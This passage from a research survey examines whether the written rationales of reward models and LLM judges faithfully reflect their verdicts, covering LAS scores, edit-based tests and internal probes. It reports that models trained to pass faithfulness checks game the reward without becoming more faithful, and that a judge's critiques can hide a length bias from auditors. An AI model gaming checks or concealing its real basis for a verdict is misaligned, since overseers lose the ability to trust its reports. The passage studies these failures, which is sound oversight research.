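Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the simulator's accuracy from 70% to 98%. The other ten are misleading and lower it from 70% to 60%. The simulator is right 94% of the time overall, but LAS is only (28 − 10)/2 = 9 points, because the ten misleading explanations count as much as the other 90.

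The researchers used two datasets with human explanations: SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and CommonsenseQA. Some of their explainers received the answer, like PARROT's teacher, and others didn't, like LatentRM's generator. In two designs the explanation fed into the model's prediction, and in the other two the model only learned to predict and explain side by side.

| Source of explanations | Simulator accuracy, SNLI (%) | LAS, SNLI | Simulator accuracy, CommonsenseQA (%) | LAS, CommonsenseQA |
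|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.4 | 4.3 | 90.1 | 14.7 |
| Given the answer, used for prediction | 99.8 | 6.7 | 88.5 | 10.3 |
| Not given the answer, used for prediction | 93.9 | 0.6 | 82.2 | 3.8 |
| Given the answer, side by side | 100.0 | 4.3 | 92.3 | −1.3 |
| Not given the answer, side by side | 93.7 | −15.8 | 81.1 | −7.1 |

Explainers that received the answer did better in every pairing, which somewhat supports conditioning on the label. Simulator accuracy did not predict LAS well. For example, the side-by-side explainer that received the answer had the highest simulator accuracy on CommonsenseQA but a slightly negative LAS.

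Human explanations also leaked the label, about 85% of the time on CommonsenseQA and 97% on SNLI. The SNLI explanations come from the dataset in which Carton and colleagues suspected that a rationale's form revealed its label. When Hase and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate explanations, leakage was the best predictor of a high rating, and LAS had no clear relationship with the ratings. Asking people whether a critique is convincing could therefore reward critiques that restate the label.

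LAS doesn't fully solve the problem either. A bare label raises the simulator's accuracy to 100%, so it scores at least as well as any real reason that also leaks. With only two possible labels, a simulator that guesses from an uninformative critique will be right half the time, so about half of such critiques would count as leaking. Hase and colleagues also tested a graded measure that would suit preferences better, based on the probability the simulator assigns to the answer when it sees only the explanation.

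### Does the stated reasoning drive the verdict?

A more direct test of faithfulness is to change what the rationale mentions. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for scalar reward models, which output only a score. An explainer receives two responses and suggests behaviors that might have earned one of them the higher score. A language model then adds the behavior to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. An explanation passes if the reward model's score rises after the addition and falls after the removal. *RewardExplainer* then trains the explainer to prefer explanations that pass.

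For one reward model, this training raised a 4-billion-parameter explainer's accuracy at predicting preferences from 73.6% to 91.6%. The share of its explanations that passed the editing test in both directions rose from 32.3% to 48.4%, but about half still failed. The editor may cause some of these failures, since a clumsy rewrite can lower a score for unrelated reasons. Passing is also partly luck, since about a quarter of explanations would pass if edits moved scores at random and any change in the right direction counted.

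We can test whether a judge's reasoning affects its verdict by replacing the reasoning. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) describes a judge that reasons in numerical vectors instead of words before giving a verdict. On 398 pairs, changing one criterion in its instructions moved its preference by an average of 4.58 on the log-odds scale. When the researchers kept the original instructions and inserted only the vectors from the run with the changed criterion, the preference moved by 2.75, enough to turn an even chance into 94%. The reasoning clearly affected the verdict, but the effect was small when only the early vectors were inserted and grew as more were included. The later vectors might therefore contain little more than the conclusion.

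Written reasoning has the same ambiguity. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that when a judge model reasons first, its reasoning already commits it to a verdict before it writes the verdict itself. Swapping in different reasoning would probably change the verdict, but this wouldn't show that the reasons given had produced the conclusion. Deleting the concluding sentences before the swap would make the test more informative.

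Other researchers look for causes inside the network. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) separates three questions: whether an internal state predicts the verdict, whether changing that state changes the verdict, and whether the judge used it to reach the verdict. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) answers only the first. In four judges, internal activity before the verdict predicted whether swapping the order of two responses would reverse the decision. The paper's conclusion states that this doesn't establish that the judges used that activity to decide. Still, if swapping the order alone reverses a judge's verdict, the order must have affected it, and a critique that mentions only content is at best incomplete.

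Training a model to pass such tests can make the tests unreliable. *CRoS* (2026) examines rewards given when a model's answer changes after its reasoning is cut short or has mistakes inserted, since a changed answer is taken as evidence that the reasoning matters. Cutting text also removes information, so a model can earn the reward without relying on its reasoning more faithfully. Models trained this way put less useful information into their reasoning. Those trained with inserted mistakes explored and corrected themselves less, presumably because a model that notices a mistake and recovers from it loses the reward. He et al. also train their explainer on its own test, but it can't alter the reward model it explains.

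### LatentRM's two sets of scores

LatentRM scores every response twice, once in text written by its generator and once with its scalar head. Lee and colleagues plotted the gap between the best and worst responses under each score. When the written scores ranked the responses correctly, the scalar head usually did too, by a wide margin. When the written scores were wrong, the scalar head often still ranked the responses correctly. In the version with separate training objectives, it did so much less often.

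Lee and colleagues conclude that the scalar head uses the critique as evidence rather than simply copying the written scores. They think the generator focuses on useful reasoning because its reward doesn't require the written scores to be right. For instance, a critique might accurately describe a serious error and then give the response 8 out of 10.

The same pattern would appear if the scalar head ignored the critique on those pairs. The head also receives the responses, so it can correct for a bad critique by judging them directly. Ignoring the critique on every pair would be posterior collapse. That is unlikely, because LatentRM beats a scalar model without critiques by seven points on RM-Bench. But that average doesn't isolate the pairs where the written scores are wrong, which is where the two readings differ.

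Swapping in critiques from other comparisons for those pairs alone would distinguish the two readings. This is the test suggested earlier for posterior collapse, but Lee and colleagues' analysis doesn't include it. Paraphrasing the critiques would also be a useful test, because a generator that learns only to help its scorer could develop wording that the scorer interprets differently from a human reader. Under either reading, someone who trusts the written scores will sometimes be misled about which response LatentRM ranks higher.

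### What a merely predictive rationale is good for

A rationale can be useful even if it isn't the annotator's reason. For example, anyone can look at the picture to check a critique's claim that an edit removed a fence. The critique can also guide a correction, as in the refinement loop of *RationalRewards*.

Written reasons can improve training too. Wang, Liu and colleagues' reward for matching human reasons raised accuracy on JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult comparisons, from 70.0% to 79.1% for a 14-billion-parameter model and from 75.7% to 82.0% for a 30-billion-parameter one. A chatbot trained with the larger reward model scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% when the reward model had learned from verdicts alone. These gains don't depend on whether the annotators reported their true motives. It is enough that their remarks pointed to real differences between the responses.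 (In the HelpSteer2 experiments, training a model to reproduce whole justifications didn't help, so the way the reasons enter training probably matters.)

This defence works better for checking the outputs than for checking the judge. PARROT's text-only filter can't verify claims about the images, so someone still has to check them. And a judge that favors long answers can fill its critiques with true remarks about accuracy and clarity. An auditor would miss this bias by reading only the critiques, but would expose it by padding some answers and having the judge score them again.
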